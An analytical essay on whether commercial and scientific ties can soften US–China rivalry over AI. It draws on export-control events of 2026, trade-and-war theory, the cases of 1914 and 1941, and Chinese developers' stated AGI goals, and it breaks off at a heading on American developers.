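# Do the American and Chinese AI communities share interests, and can commerce soften the rivalry?

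## What is the disagreement about, and who are the parties?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and their industries have developed close ties. Chinese companies train models on American chips, American companies build products on Chinese models, and researchers in both countries read one another's papers. But the two governments see each other as rivals. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Chinese government has pushed its own companies to use Chinese chips.

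Optimists hold that shared scientific aims and profits give the United States and China a reason to cooperate on AI, and a group of people who will press for it. Their opponents hold that the rivalry comes first and limits how far scientists and companies can cooperate. Both sides can cite events from one week in November 2026. On 16 November, as President Donald Trump set out for China, his administration tightened the chip rules again. Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi that with the two of them in charge "we are never going to have a problem".

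### Four terms and a few dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, defines it as "the ability to replace human cognitive labor". "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, which is further off. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between their governments is therefore about AI in general.

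Compute is processing power, which depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast each one works and how long they run. A company needs it to train a model and again to run the model for customers. In an April 2026 interview with Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that a country that can run a million copies of a hacking model is far more dangerous than one that can run a thousand.

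Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can recall the model after its release. Users reach a closed model only through its owner's servers, so the owner can cut off their access.

An export control forbids selling a product abroad or requires a government licence to do so. The rule of 16 November goes further by restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). These companies had been renting the chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, so the chips never entered China. The rule also requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for American licences, because US officials see a higher risk there that buyers will pass the chips on to China. Systems that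 online retailers and social media companies use are exempt.

The main dates are these:

- 7 October 2022: first broad US controls on AI chips for China
- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear weapons
- January 2025: the Chinese developer DeepSeek becomes world-famous
- July 2025: US and Chinese AI action plans; the US reopens sales of Nvidia's H20 chip
- December 2025: Trump announces sales of the stronger H200
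- 14–15 May 2026: Trump–Xi summit, Beijing
- 24 September 2026: Trump–Xi summit, Washington
- 12 November 2026: Huang resigns from Nvidia
- 16 November 2026: US rule on overseas data centres
- 19 November 2026: Trump–Xi summit, Shenzhen

### Who is involved, and what each party wants

Researchers want colleagues, readers and chips to run their experiments on. Kevin Werbach, a policy scholar at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, helped to organise a workshop on AI governance at Peking University in May 2025. He writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025) that scholars from both countries showed great interest in new ways of regulating AI. Xiao Qian, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, asks for modest joint work in *Beyond the AI Race*: exchanges on how to test models for safety, exercises that rehearse an AI failure, and a common vocabulary for risk. The engineers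 who build the models far outnumber policy scholars, and they do not divide neatly by country. Huang told Patel that China has half of the world's AI researchers and that most researchers in the AI labs are Chinese.

AI developers, the companies that train the models, want customers, talent and compute. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, also wants the United States to stay ahead, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports export controls. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, to give companies time to fix them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is best known for giving its models away. Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years in technology businesses in both countries, writes in his essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that DeepSeek did this to attract research talent.

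Chinese developers differ widely in how much they rely on foreign markets. Graylin reports that MiniMax earns roughly 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, though not necessarily in the United States. Z.ai earns more than 60% of its revenue by installing models on its business customers' own machines. A break with foreign markets would affect the two companies differently.

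Chip and cloud suppliers want high sales and customers who find it hard to leave. Nvidia's case for selling to China rests on both. Programmers who learn its software tend to stay with its chips, and in Fortune (2025) Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called it a mistake not to have Chinese researchers build on American technology. Huang has since resigned, and finance chief Colette Kress is running the company for now, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*. Huawei, a Chinese rival in AI chips, benefits when Nvidia's chips stay out of China, because that leaves more buyers for its own. Alibaba, which rents out computing online, publishes its Qwen models openly to bring customers to its cloud.

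Governments want security, growth and a lead over the other side. In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Emmie Hine compares the two governments' AI action plans of July 2025. The American plan is titled *Winning the Race* and opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The Chinese plan proposes a global system of AI governance through the United Nations, language that Hine attributes partly to conviction and partly to diplomacy. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts an American economy that stakes its growth on the most advanced models with a Chinese one that spreads narrower investments across manufacturing and consumer products.

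The American government is divided over AI trade with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Six days later the Commerce Department issued the data-centre rule, which his own department had written with the National Security Council. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration at odds with itself over how to regulate AI chip sales.

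### The two arguments

The optimistic argument has three premises:

1. The AI communities of the two countries share goals, and many of their members profit from one another's work.
2. People who profit from a tie defend it.
3. Their pressure on governments, and their contacts across the border, give governments room to cooperate.

If all three hold, closer scientific and commercial ties should make cooperation on AI more likely.

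Huang and Graylin each defend parts of this view. Huang told Patel that a research dialogue with China is probably the safest course, and that researchers on the two sides need to agree on what not to use AI for. Graylin stresses that Chinese labs compete with one another to survive. He says they published their models for ordinary business reasons, not on state instructions, so they can be expected to respond to commercial incentives as other companies do.

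The premise about profit looks the shakiest. People defend ties that they profit from, but some people profit from the rivalry. Huawei, for example, gains when Nvidia leaves China. Graylin himself observes that the loudest believers in a decisive race to AGI are AI labs and their investors, who would like lighter regulation and more public money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an earlier case. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and including many industry insiders, recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on semiconductors. The optimist therefore has to show that the companies that profit from ties with China outweigh those that profit from the rivalry.

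The opposing argument is shorter, with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments rank security above profit.
2. AI is a source of military and economic power.
3. So ties between the two AI communities survive only where the state permits them.

The premise about power has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, whoever first reaches something like AGI wins outright. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes this view to many American policymakers and think tanks. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, expects superintelligence to bring "a decisive military advantage". Graylin doubts that any such lead would last. He notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and in spring 2026 he estimated the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from twelve to fourteen.

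Graylin may be right about that, but the opposing argument mostly holds, because a government that expects only a temporary advantage from AI still has a reason to keep its rival from getting it first. Patel cited the model Mythos, arguing that a lead of even a few months gave American companies time to repair their software. Huang replied that China already has enough compute to train such a model, and that the United States would lose the Chinese chip market for nothing. By the end, Patel was insisting that any extra compute helps Chinese labs, and Huang that any extra sale helps American industry. Both claims can be true, but Patel and Huang disagree about how much weight each effect deserves.

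The conclusion establishes less than it seems to, since hardly anyone denies that, smuggling aside, a company needs permission to ship what a licence covers. The disagreement is over whether companies and researchers can change what the state permits, and the history of the data-centre rule gives each side some support. In early 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on global chip sales and would replace it. It then did nothing until November 2026. In the meantime, The Korea Times reports, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres that Chinese AI companies use. Trade therefore had a wide opening for well over a year, but the government narrowed it within a week of Huang's resignation, during preparations for a friendly summit.

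### Does the interest exist, do the parties see it, and can they act on it?

Two parties have converging interests when each would gain from the same outcome. Even so, they may not know this, trust each other or be free to act on it. People who argue about shared interests often fail to separate these questions.

The easiest claim to defend is that some shared interest exists. Xiao describes a case in which one country's AI system malfunctions and the other country mistakes the failure for an attack, which benefits neither government. The shared interest is narrow, though. Both countries would gain from fewer accidents, but it is much less clear that both would gain from weaker AI tools. Werbach points out that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software, also have military or intelligence value, and he expects neither country to give them up.

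It is harder to judge whether the parties see a common interest, because they can agree on wording and still disagree. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, both governments spoke of stability. Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their official accounts and found that they meant different things by it. The White House presented a package of deals, while the Chinese government presented a doctrine about how the two powers should get along. Xiao sees a lack of trust as the main obstacle, because it leads each side to read the other's precautions as hostile moves.

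Other parties see the shared interest but cannot act on it. Nvidia wanted to sell its H200 chip to Chinese companies, and the US government had lifted its ban, but Chinese buyers also needed their own government's approval. According to Graylin, remarks by the US commerce secretary in spring 2026 suggested that no H200s had been sold. Graylin is optimistic about Chinese companies, but he concedes that the state can still direct them when it sees critical national interests at stake.

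Graylin uses two games from game theory that help distinguish these obstacles. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it alone gets nothing, so each will try for it only if confident that the other will too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Confidence in the other player does not help in this game because it only makes cheating safer.

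Graylin thinks the commercial side of AI resembles a Stag Hunt and the security side a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the two countries playing both repeatedly. Repetition makes cooperation easier, since a player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. (He goes too far in calling tit-for-tat, or copying the other player's last move, mathematically optimal, because no single strategy is best against every opponent.) But repetition helps only if the players expect further rounds. A government that believes the first country to reach AGI will dominate for good expects a last round, in which the threat of later punishment no longer deters cheating.

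## Does trade restrain rivals? What theory and history say

Trade could change the games that Graylin describes by making cheating less profitable. If the United States and China each earn a great deal from the other, a government that breaks off cooperation also loses those earnings. Political scientists call the idea that trade makes war less likely the commercial peace. It dates back at least to Montesquieu, whose claim that "the natural effect of trade is to bring about peace" opens *Make Trade Not War?*, by the economists Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008).

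Nearly all the research on whether trade restrains rivals concerns armed conflict. Two governments can stay at peace and still refuse to sell each other chips or discuss AI accidents, so proof that trade prevents wars would only partly support the optimistic view. The reasoning about gains and dependence applies more directly to chips, because it explains why a government might turn down a deal that would make its country richer.

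### How trade could keep the peace

The simplest way trade could restrain rivals is by making a rupture expensive. In 1910 the English journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest no longer paid. Wealth in an advanced economy consists largely of credit and contracts, which depend on confidence. Confiscating them destroys that confidence, and the losses spread to the conqueror's own banks and firms, while a conqueror who leaves them alone gains nothing by conquering. Angell claimed only that war was futile, though people often remember him as having declared it impossible shortly before 1914. Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, thought even this went too far, because conquest could bring some economic gain, though much less than the war would cost. Jones's weaker claim is enough to support the argument that trade discourages war, provided that leaders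 weigh the gain against the cost.

Martin and colleagues built a model to explain why leaders sometimes fight even when they can work out that war would leave the two countries worse off overall. In the model, two governments bargain over how to divide the benefits of peace. Each knows more than the other about its own army and how much its people would bear. Each has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do in a war, to win concessions, and a reason to understate it, to be sure of a deal. When war would leave the pair only slightly worse off than peace, the incentive to exaggerate is stronger and some talks fail. Trade increases the difference between the two countries' combined benefits in peace and in war. The probability of escalation in the model rises with uncertainty about the other side and falls with the square of that difference.

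But the gap depends on how much each country would lose if trade between them stopped. A country that can buy the same goods elsewhere loses less. Martin and colleagues therefore predict that trade between two countries makes a war between them less likely, while their trade with the rest of the world makes it more likely.

Another problem with the argument is that war often doesn't stop trade. Grinberg (2021), in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, argues that states have good reasons to keep trading with an enemy during a war, and that these are strongest when the two economies depend on each other most. If leaders expect to keep much of the trade, the fear of losing it will not hold them back. Grinberg concludes that economic ties could not prevent a conflict between the United States and China from escalating.

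Trade also creates exporters, importers, investors and employees who want to protect it, and optimists assume that people will defend the ties they profit from. In a review of the political scientist Dale Copeland's book on trade and war, Benjamin Fordham points out how this premise can fail (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). Trade harms some groups, and those that would gain from less of it may promote hostility to get it. Even groups that benefit from trade may want their government to use force against a third country that threatens their business. We cannot tell from total trade which of these groups has the most political influence.

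The remaining mechanism concerns information. Threats are easy to make, so governments bluff, and a rival who misjudges a bluff may end up in a war neither side wanted. In "The Capitalist Peace" (2007), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that open financial markets make threats more believable. A leader who threatens war frightens investors, who move their money out. If the leader keeps threatening anyway, the other side learns without a battle that the threat is serious. Gartzke gives two other causes of peace. In rich economies it is usually cheaper to buy resources than to seize and hold the land they come from, and countries with similar interests have less to fight about. He found that these conditions accounted for much of the peace that other scholars had credited to democracy.

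A real conflict of interest remains even after costly signals have cleared up a misunderstanding. If the American and Chinese governments each knew exactly how much the other cared about leading in AI, they might avoid an accidental clash but still disagree about everything else.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described an ideal type they called complex interdependence, in which societies deal with one another through many channels, security does not automatically outrank other issues, and governments do not use force against each other. Military strength then achieves little. Real relationships resemble this ideal type to different degrees. The American and Chinese AI communities easily meet the condition about channels but not the one about security, since a security rule can close a profitable business within days.

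Keohane and Nye also distinguished two kinds of dependence that people often confuse. A country is sensitive to a cut-off if it suffers before it has time to adjust, and vulnerable if it still suffers after adjusting. A Chinese AI company that loses its supply of Nvidia chips is certainly sensitive. Whether it is also vulnerable depends on how good Chinese chips become and how soon.

### Trade that strengthens a rival

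Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that whatever a country gains from trade is also what it would lose if the trade stopped, so the partner that would lose less can threaten to stop it. His main concern was Nazi Germany. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Losing that trade would have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only a nuisance for Germany, so the prospect restrained Bulgaria far more and gave Germany a means of pressure. Later writers on "weaponized interdependence" have studied this kind of pressure in global networks.

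Joanne Gowa argued in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994) that trade with a rival can strengthen its military. Trade makes an economy more efficient, which frees workers and capital, and the government can put some of them into its armed forces. Gowa called this a security externality because it affects the security of people outside the transaction. The exporting company ignores it because the company keeps the profit while the whole country bears the danger. Gowa therefore expected trade to be freer among allies, who benefit from each other's strength, than between adversaries. Her argument applies to soybeans as well as weapons. AI chips raise the problem in two ways, because they make the buyer's economy more productive and can also run military software.

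Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that states look at the size of the other side's gain as well as their own. His formula for the value that a state puts on a deal is:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between them. A state with k = 0 cares only about its own gain. Grieco expected k to be low between close allies and high between adversaries.

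Suppose, for illustration, that a chip sale gives the seller's country a gain of 5 and the buyer's country a gain of 8. If the seller subtracts k times the gap of 3, the deal is worth 5 − 3k to it. The seller accepts at k = 1, when the deal is worth 2, and refuses at k = 2, when it is worth −1. The sale fails whenever k is above 5/3, although it would have made both countries richer.

A higher price might make the deal acceptable. If the buyer pays 1.5 more, each side gains 6.5, and with no gap between them the seller accepts at any value of k. Worries about relative gains can therefore lead to haggling rather than refusal. But this works only if money is a fair substitute for computing power. Officials who fear what a rival's army could do with the chips would not feel safer because the rival had paid more for them.

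The example also assumes that neither side gains anything if the seller refuses, but the buyer can often get something similar elsewhere. If a substitute gives the buyer a gain of s, a seller who refuses gains nothing and faces a gap of s, which Grieco's formula values at −ks. The table shows how much this matters.

| Weight on the gap (k) | Seller sells | Seller refuses, no substitute | Seller refuses, substitute worth 2 | Seller refuses, substitute worth 4 |
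|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 6 | −13 | 0 | −12 | −24 |

With a substitute worth 2, the seller should refuse only if k is above 5. With a substitute worth 3 or more, the seller should never refuse, however much it fears the buyer. Much of the disagreement between Patel and Huang is about the substitute's value, which Huang in effect puts high and Patel low. The table leaves out time, which complicates both positions, because a refusal this year gives Chinese chipmakers more customers and so a better chance of improving the substitute by next year.

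Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal each answered the relative-gains argument in 1991. Powell held that a state's concern about a rival's larger gain depends on whether the rival might use that gain in a war. Where war would be too destructive to be a serious option, the state has little reason to worry. Snidal agreed that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two rivals whose bargain already resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma. He showed that they matter much less where the underlying game makes cooperation easier, and less still with more than two competitors, because a state that turns down a deal with one rival may fall behind all the others.

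Powell and Snidal are right about trade in general, but AI is close to the case in which they concede the point. The United States and China are well ahead of everyone else, so the contest is nearly a two-player one, and both governments treat AI as a source of military power. Nuclear weapons make AI a weaker match for that case, because they would make war between the two extremely destructive. Powell's reasoning also implies that k should vary with the product and its use. The exemptions in the American data-centre rule are consistent with this.

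### What the buyer expects to happen next

A buyer that does not care about relative gains (k = 0) may still refuse a deal because it fears losing the supply later. In the same chip sale, suppose the chips are worth 8 to such a buyer, which will build its data centres and software around them. It sees a 50% chance that the seller's government will later cut off the supply, causing it a loss of 20. The expected value of the deal is 8 − (0.5 × 20) = −2, so the buyer refuses. It would accept only if it put the chance of a cut-off below 40%. If a government licenses chip sales but can stop them at any time, there may therefore be no buyers.

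Copeland put this kind of forecast at the centre of *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). According to his trade expectations theory, present trade matters less than the trade that leaders expect. Leaders who expect trade to continue have a reason to keep the peace. Those who expect to lose access to vital goods and markets may see war as the lesser evil, even while trade is still high. In his review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Jack Snyder writes that considerable evidence supports both the liberal view that interdependence raises the cost of war and the realist view that it makes states vulnerable. Copeland tries to explain when each view is correct.

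In his reply to the reviews that McAllister and colleagues collected, Copeland uses an example to show how he measures dependence on trade. Two countries, X and Y, start with economies of 100 units each. Trade raises Y's economy to 110. If X then stops trading, Y falls to 85, because its industries have specialised and cannot quickly change back. Liberals count the 10 units Y gains from trade, and realists count the 15 units by which it ends up worse off than before it traded. Copeland adds the two, so Y's dependence is 25. X gains 7 from trade and would fall to 95 if trade stopped, so its dependence is only 12. Copeland expects the forecasts of Y, the more dependent country, to decide between peace and war.

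Patrick Shea, another of the reviewers, objects that Y can retrain its workers, rebuild its industries and climb back to 100. Copeland accepts this but thinks Y is still in danger, because by the time it recovers, X may have reached 120 and two neighbours 130 and 115. A country worried about its survival compares itself with them rather than with its own past. His answer is sound, but it makes the argument depend on relative gains again, and so on the conditions that Powell and Snidal set out.

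Richard Maass objects that Copeland's theory describes two countries that trade with each other, while most of its cases involve great powers competing over a third region. The chip dispute also involves a third region, since it has spread to data centres in Malaysia and Thailand.

Fordham doubts Copeland's evidence. Copeland summarises 40 episodes between 1790 and 1991 and finds support for his theory in 86.7% of them. But he chose crises and wars, and the years leading up to them. That leaves out rivals who traded and stayed at peace, such as the United States and Britain after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96, so his method would miss any part trade played in keeping the peace between them. Fordham also thinks the theory is less new than Copeland claims, because the trade at risk in a rupture was always future trade, and scholars used present trade only as a convenient stand-in.

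These criticisms weaken the percentage more than the idea. A government deciding whether to depend on a rival probably has to guess what the rival will do next. But Copeland has not established how often such guesses lead to war, since a government could also find other suppliers or produce the goods at home.

### What the statistics show

Some statistical studies of trade and war contradict each other. John Oneal and Bruce Russett are the best-known defenders of the idea that trade promotes peace. Their *Causes of Peace* (2001) found that between 1885 and 1992, pairs of countries that traded more with each other had fewer armed disputes. Democracy and shared membership of international organisations had a similar effect. Katherine Barbieri's studies of 1996 and 2002 found that countries with close trade links fought more.

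Oneal and Russett compared the trade between two countries with the size of their economies, while Barbieri compared it with each country's total trade. If a country exports very little but sends half of its exports to one neighbour, it depends heavily on that neighbour by Barbieri's measure but hardly depends on anyone by Oneal and Russett's.

Martin and colleagues also point out that Barbieri did not control for distance. Neighbours trade more than distant countries, and they also fight more, since they have borders and minorities to fight about. An analysis that ignores distance will tend to find that countries that trade more with each other also fight more, even if neither affects the other.

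Their own data run from 1950 to 2000. Each observation is one pair of countries in one year. The main analysis has 223,788 observations, of which 1,223, or about 0.55%, involve a conflict. A conflict can be only a display of force (280 cases), a use of force (809), or a war with at least 1,000 military deaths (134).

Fighting also reduces trade, so cause and effect can run both ways. Martin and colleagues estimate that trade between two countries falls by more than a third during a conflict and takes about 17 years to return to normal. The two countries' trade with everyone else hardly changes. The fall in trade is some evidence against Grinberg, but well over half of the trade continues. To separate the two effects, Martin and colleagues related each year's conflicts to trade four years earlier and controlled for past conflicts, alliances, democracy and many other factors.

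The results match the prediction. For countries less than 1,000 km apart, the estimated chance of a conflict in 2000 was 4.46%. It would have been 4.81% if trade between the two countries had stayed at its 1970 level, and 3.41% if their trade with the rest of the world had stayed at its 1970 level. With both at their 1970 levels, it would have been 3.67%. So three decades of globalisation raised the risk between neighbours by about a fifth, because having more trading partners made countries less dependent on each existing one.

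The finding that favors optimists, that trade between two countries lowers the risk of conflict, is the weaker of the two. It reaches only the 10% level of significance in the preferred analysis, and it disappears when Martin and colleagues compare each pair only with itself over time. They attribute this to poor trade data on countries in conflict, which is plausible, and report that another method designed to deal with that problem supports the original finding. The finding that trade with third countries raises the risk holds up in nearly every check.

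Distance is a bigger obstacle to applying any of this to the United States and China. The estimated effects become extremely small beyond 2,000 km, and Washington is about 11,000 km from Beijing. Trade could still matter between them, because American forces operate close to the Chinese coast, and the distance between countries is a poor guide to where their quarrels arise. But the estimates offer little support for the claim that trade has made a war between these two countries less likely. The point about alternatives still applies. As American and Chinese companies find other suppliers and customers, they lose less from a break.

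### Britain and Germany before 1914

The First World War is the standard counterexample to the theory that trade discourages war. Britain was Germany's largest export market and the two countries had close financial ties, but they still went to war.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, argue that critics have looked at the wrong part of Europe. In the decades before 1914, the closely connected western powers generally settled their serious crises with one another without bloodshed. Germany and France, for example, came close to war over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. In eastern Europe, where economic ties were weaker, crises regularly turned violent. The war of 1914 began there, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and then spread through the alliances. The crises had also led the western powers to strengthen their promises to their eastern allies, which left decisions about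 war to the governments with the least to lose from it economically.

The quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia fits both this account and the point about alternative partners. In 1906 Austria-Hungary closed its market to Serbian livestock to pressure the Serbian government. Serbia found buyers elsewhere, and by 1914 the two countries had much less trade to lose.

Other facts fit Gartzke and Lupu's argument less well. Germany was Russia's largest trading partner, yet the two were among the first to declare war. Britain's alliances did not oblige it to fight in the way the argument might suggest, and its cabinet debated the decision until the last days. Commercial and financial links can also create tension as well as promote peace, according to *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, Engelsberg Ideas' review of William Mulligan's history of the war's economic origins.

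The war of 1914 shows that heavy trade is not enough to prevent great powers from fighting each other, or to keep them out of a conflict that starts elsewhere and draws them in through their commitments to others. The United States and China could end up fighting in this way over Taiwan or the Philippines, an American ally. But one war cannot show that trade had no restraining effect, since Britain and Germany might have fought sooner without it.

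### Japan in 1941

Japan depended on the United States for most of its oil while it fought a war of conquest in China that the American government opposed. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

Copeland treats this as a leading example of his theory. Japanese leaders knew that their economy might eventually recover from the loss of American oil, but they expected the United States and the Soviet Union, which had their own oil, to overtake Japan as regional military powers in the meantime. The Japanese government tried three rounds of diplomacy in 1941 to get the sanctions relaxed. Japan moved decisively to war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not give way.

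Shea argues that a theory about expectations should predict an attack before the oil stops, but Japan attacked afterwards. He also notes that, on Copeland's own account, Japan would have gone to war anyway, probably against the Soviet Union if its oil had been restored. Copeland replies that Japan attacked later because states try to repair trade before they fight over it. He agrees that a war was coming, but says the question is why Japan fought the United States. He thinks Roosevelt kept the sanctions in place because a well-supplied Japan would have attacked the Soviet Union when the Soviets were needed against Hitler.

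If Copeland is right about that, the embargo determined where Japan fought, and lifting it would not have brought peace. This is a much narrower lesson than the popular one that cutting off a rival's supplies provokes an attack.

Domestic politics narrows it further. Copeland finds little evidence that Japanese leaders discussed pressure at home when they chose war. Fordham answers that this pressure had already shaped the leadership, since political assassinations had helped determine who was left to make the decision. The men who remained valued Japan's standing as a great power so highly that they accepted a war many of them expected to lose. Other leaders might have read the same oil figures and chosen to withdraw from China.

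The case is also a poor test between rival theories. A defender of the commercial peace can say that trade restrained Japan from attacking the United States until the embargo left it with no trade to lose, while Copeland can say that the prospect of losing that trade permanently drove Japan to act. Both accounts fit the order of events. Neither gets much support from the years before 1941, when Japan invaded China despite depending on American oil.

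Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, also draw on the Second World War, and their argument applies more directly to the dispute over chips. They argue that when a stronger state can limit a weaker state's ability to invest and grow, the weaker state may prefer war, even if it is rising. The danger is greater where institutions do little to restrain the stronger state, and where the weaker state has only a small sphere of influence. Chinese officials who see American export controls as an attempt to hold back their whole economy could believe they are in that position.

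The comparison with 1941 is less alarming, however, because chips differ from oil. A navy burns its oil, so every month of the embargo weakened Japan and gave its leaders a reason to strike early. A data centre can use the same chips for years. Japan could not produce enough oil at home, whereas Chinese companies already make AI chips, though weaker ones. The American controls apply to advanced chips, while most other trade between the two countries continues. Four years after the first controls, the Chinese government had put its effort into building substitutes, and Xi had met Trump three times in 2026.

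## Do American and Chinese AI developers want the same thing from AGI?

Whether trade can restrain the United States and China depends partly on what each expects to gain by winning at AI. A government has little reason to give up a profitable relationship if it thinks AI will make both countries richer, but it might give up almost anything to be first if it thinks the first country to reach AGI will dominate the other. Having the same goal is little evidence of shared interests, since competitors in a race also have the same goal. Optimists therefore need more evidence than the fact that developers in both countries say they are trying to build AGI.

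### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met investors for four hours in May 2026. Two days later, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that he was putting AGI research ahead of profit. In June, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had told investors this repeatedly. An apparent transcript leaked in July. Huxiu published the Chinese text as *梁文锋投资者交流会* ("Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting", 2026), with a warning that software transcribed the recording and that names and numbers may be wrong. DeepSeek had not confirmed the transcript by October, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). So we can be fairly confident that Liang put AGI first, but less confident about the reasons he gave.

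In the transcript, Liang suggests that AI might one day make up 10% of the world economy. He thinks any company that tried to keep that much for itself would meet too much resistance to succeed, so a company that takes less has a better chance of reaching AGI. DeepSeek therefore publishes its models and sets its prices to recover its hardware costs in ten months. Liang says doubling the price would nearly double revenue, because customers would use about as much as before.

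Giving up revenue is better evidence of Liang's aims than a mission statement would be. But the low prices also protect DeepSeek's business. According to Huxiu's summary, other companies cannot profitably sell access to DeepSeek's open models at those prices.

Liang describes the route to AGI as a series of steps. DeepSeek's models can already reason step by step, and the company is now working on agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Next he wants models that keep learning after training, then models that improve themselves, and finally robots. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), an English translation of selected answers, he says each new model should first help DeepSeek's own researchers build the next one faster. He expects this to speed up progress, but he does not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment.

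DeepSeek's main problem is a shortage of computing power. According to the transcript, it has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American companies have. The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reports that Liang, its founder, sees the main gap with the United States as resources, not technical knowledge.

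Alibaba is more openly ambitious. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, devoted his speech at the company's cloud conference to superintelligence. According to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he said that AGI should free people from 80% of routine work, and that superintelligence would then create "super scientists" and "super engineers". He described a path from general intelligence to AI that acts on its own and then to AI that improves itself, according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025). In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), the blogger afraw called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence.

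Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports that a year later Wu suggested machines could one day do 1,000 times as much thinking as people. Alibaba also announced plans for models with up to 10 trillion parameters and for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. According to its press release, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), the model Qwen3.8-Max spent a month improving its own training in fully automated runs, and after 33 rounds its score from the testing company Artificial Analysis had risen from 40 to 45.

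Wu has a commercial interest in predicting that the world will need vastly more computing power, however, because the forecast is good for Alibaba's cloud business whether or not superintelligence arrives. But Alibaba is also spending 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years on AI infrastructure, so Wu is at least betting heavily on that demand.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), on the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, found that Chinese labs generally take AGI to mean AI "smart enough to do human work". The labs treat it as one long-term goal among several. Paul Triolo expected Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, to keep training its best models on Nvidia chips, which it has allegedly used in Southeast Asia, as long as it can get them. If so, Moonshot is probably putting the quality of its models ahead of national self-sufficiency.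 Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's chips.

Zhipu's Tang Jie seems to have ordinary business concerns. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he asks the government to ease pressure on startups and make competition between large and small companies fairer. The discussion also included the criticism that Chinese teams execute ideas efficiently but have too few people willing to bet on completely new ones.

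### What American developers say

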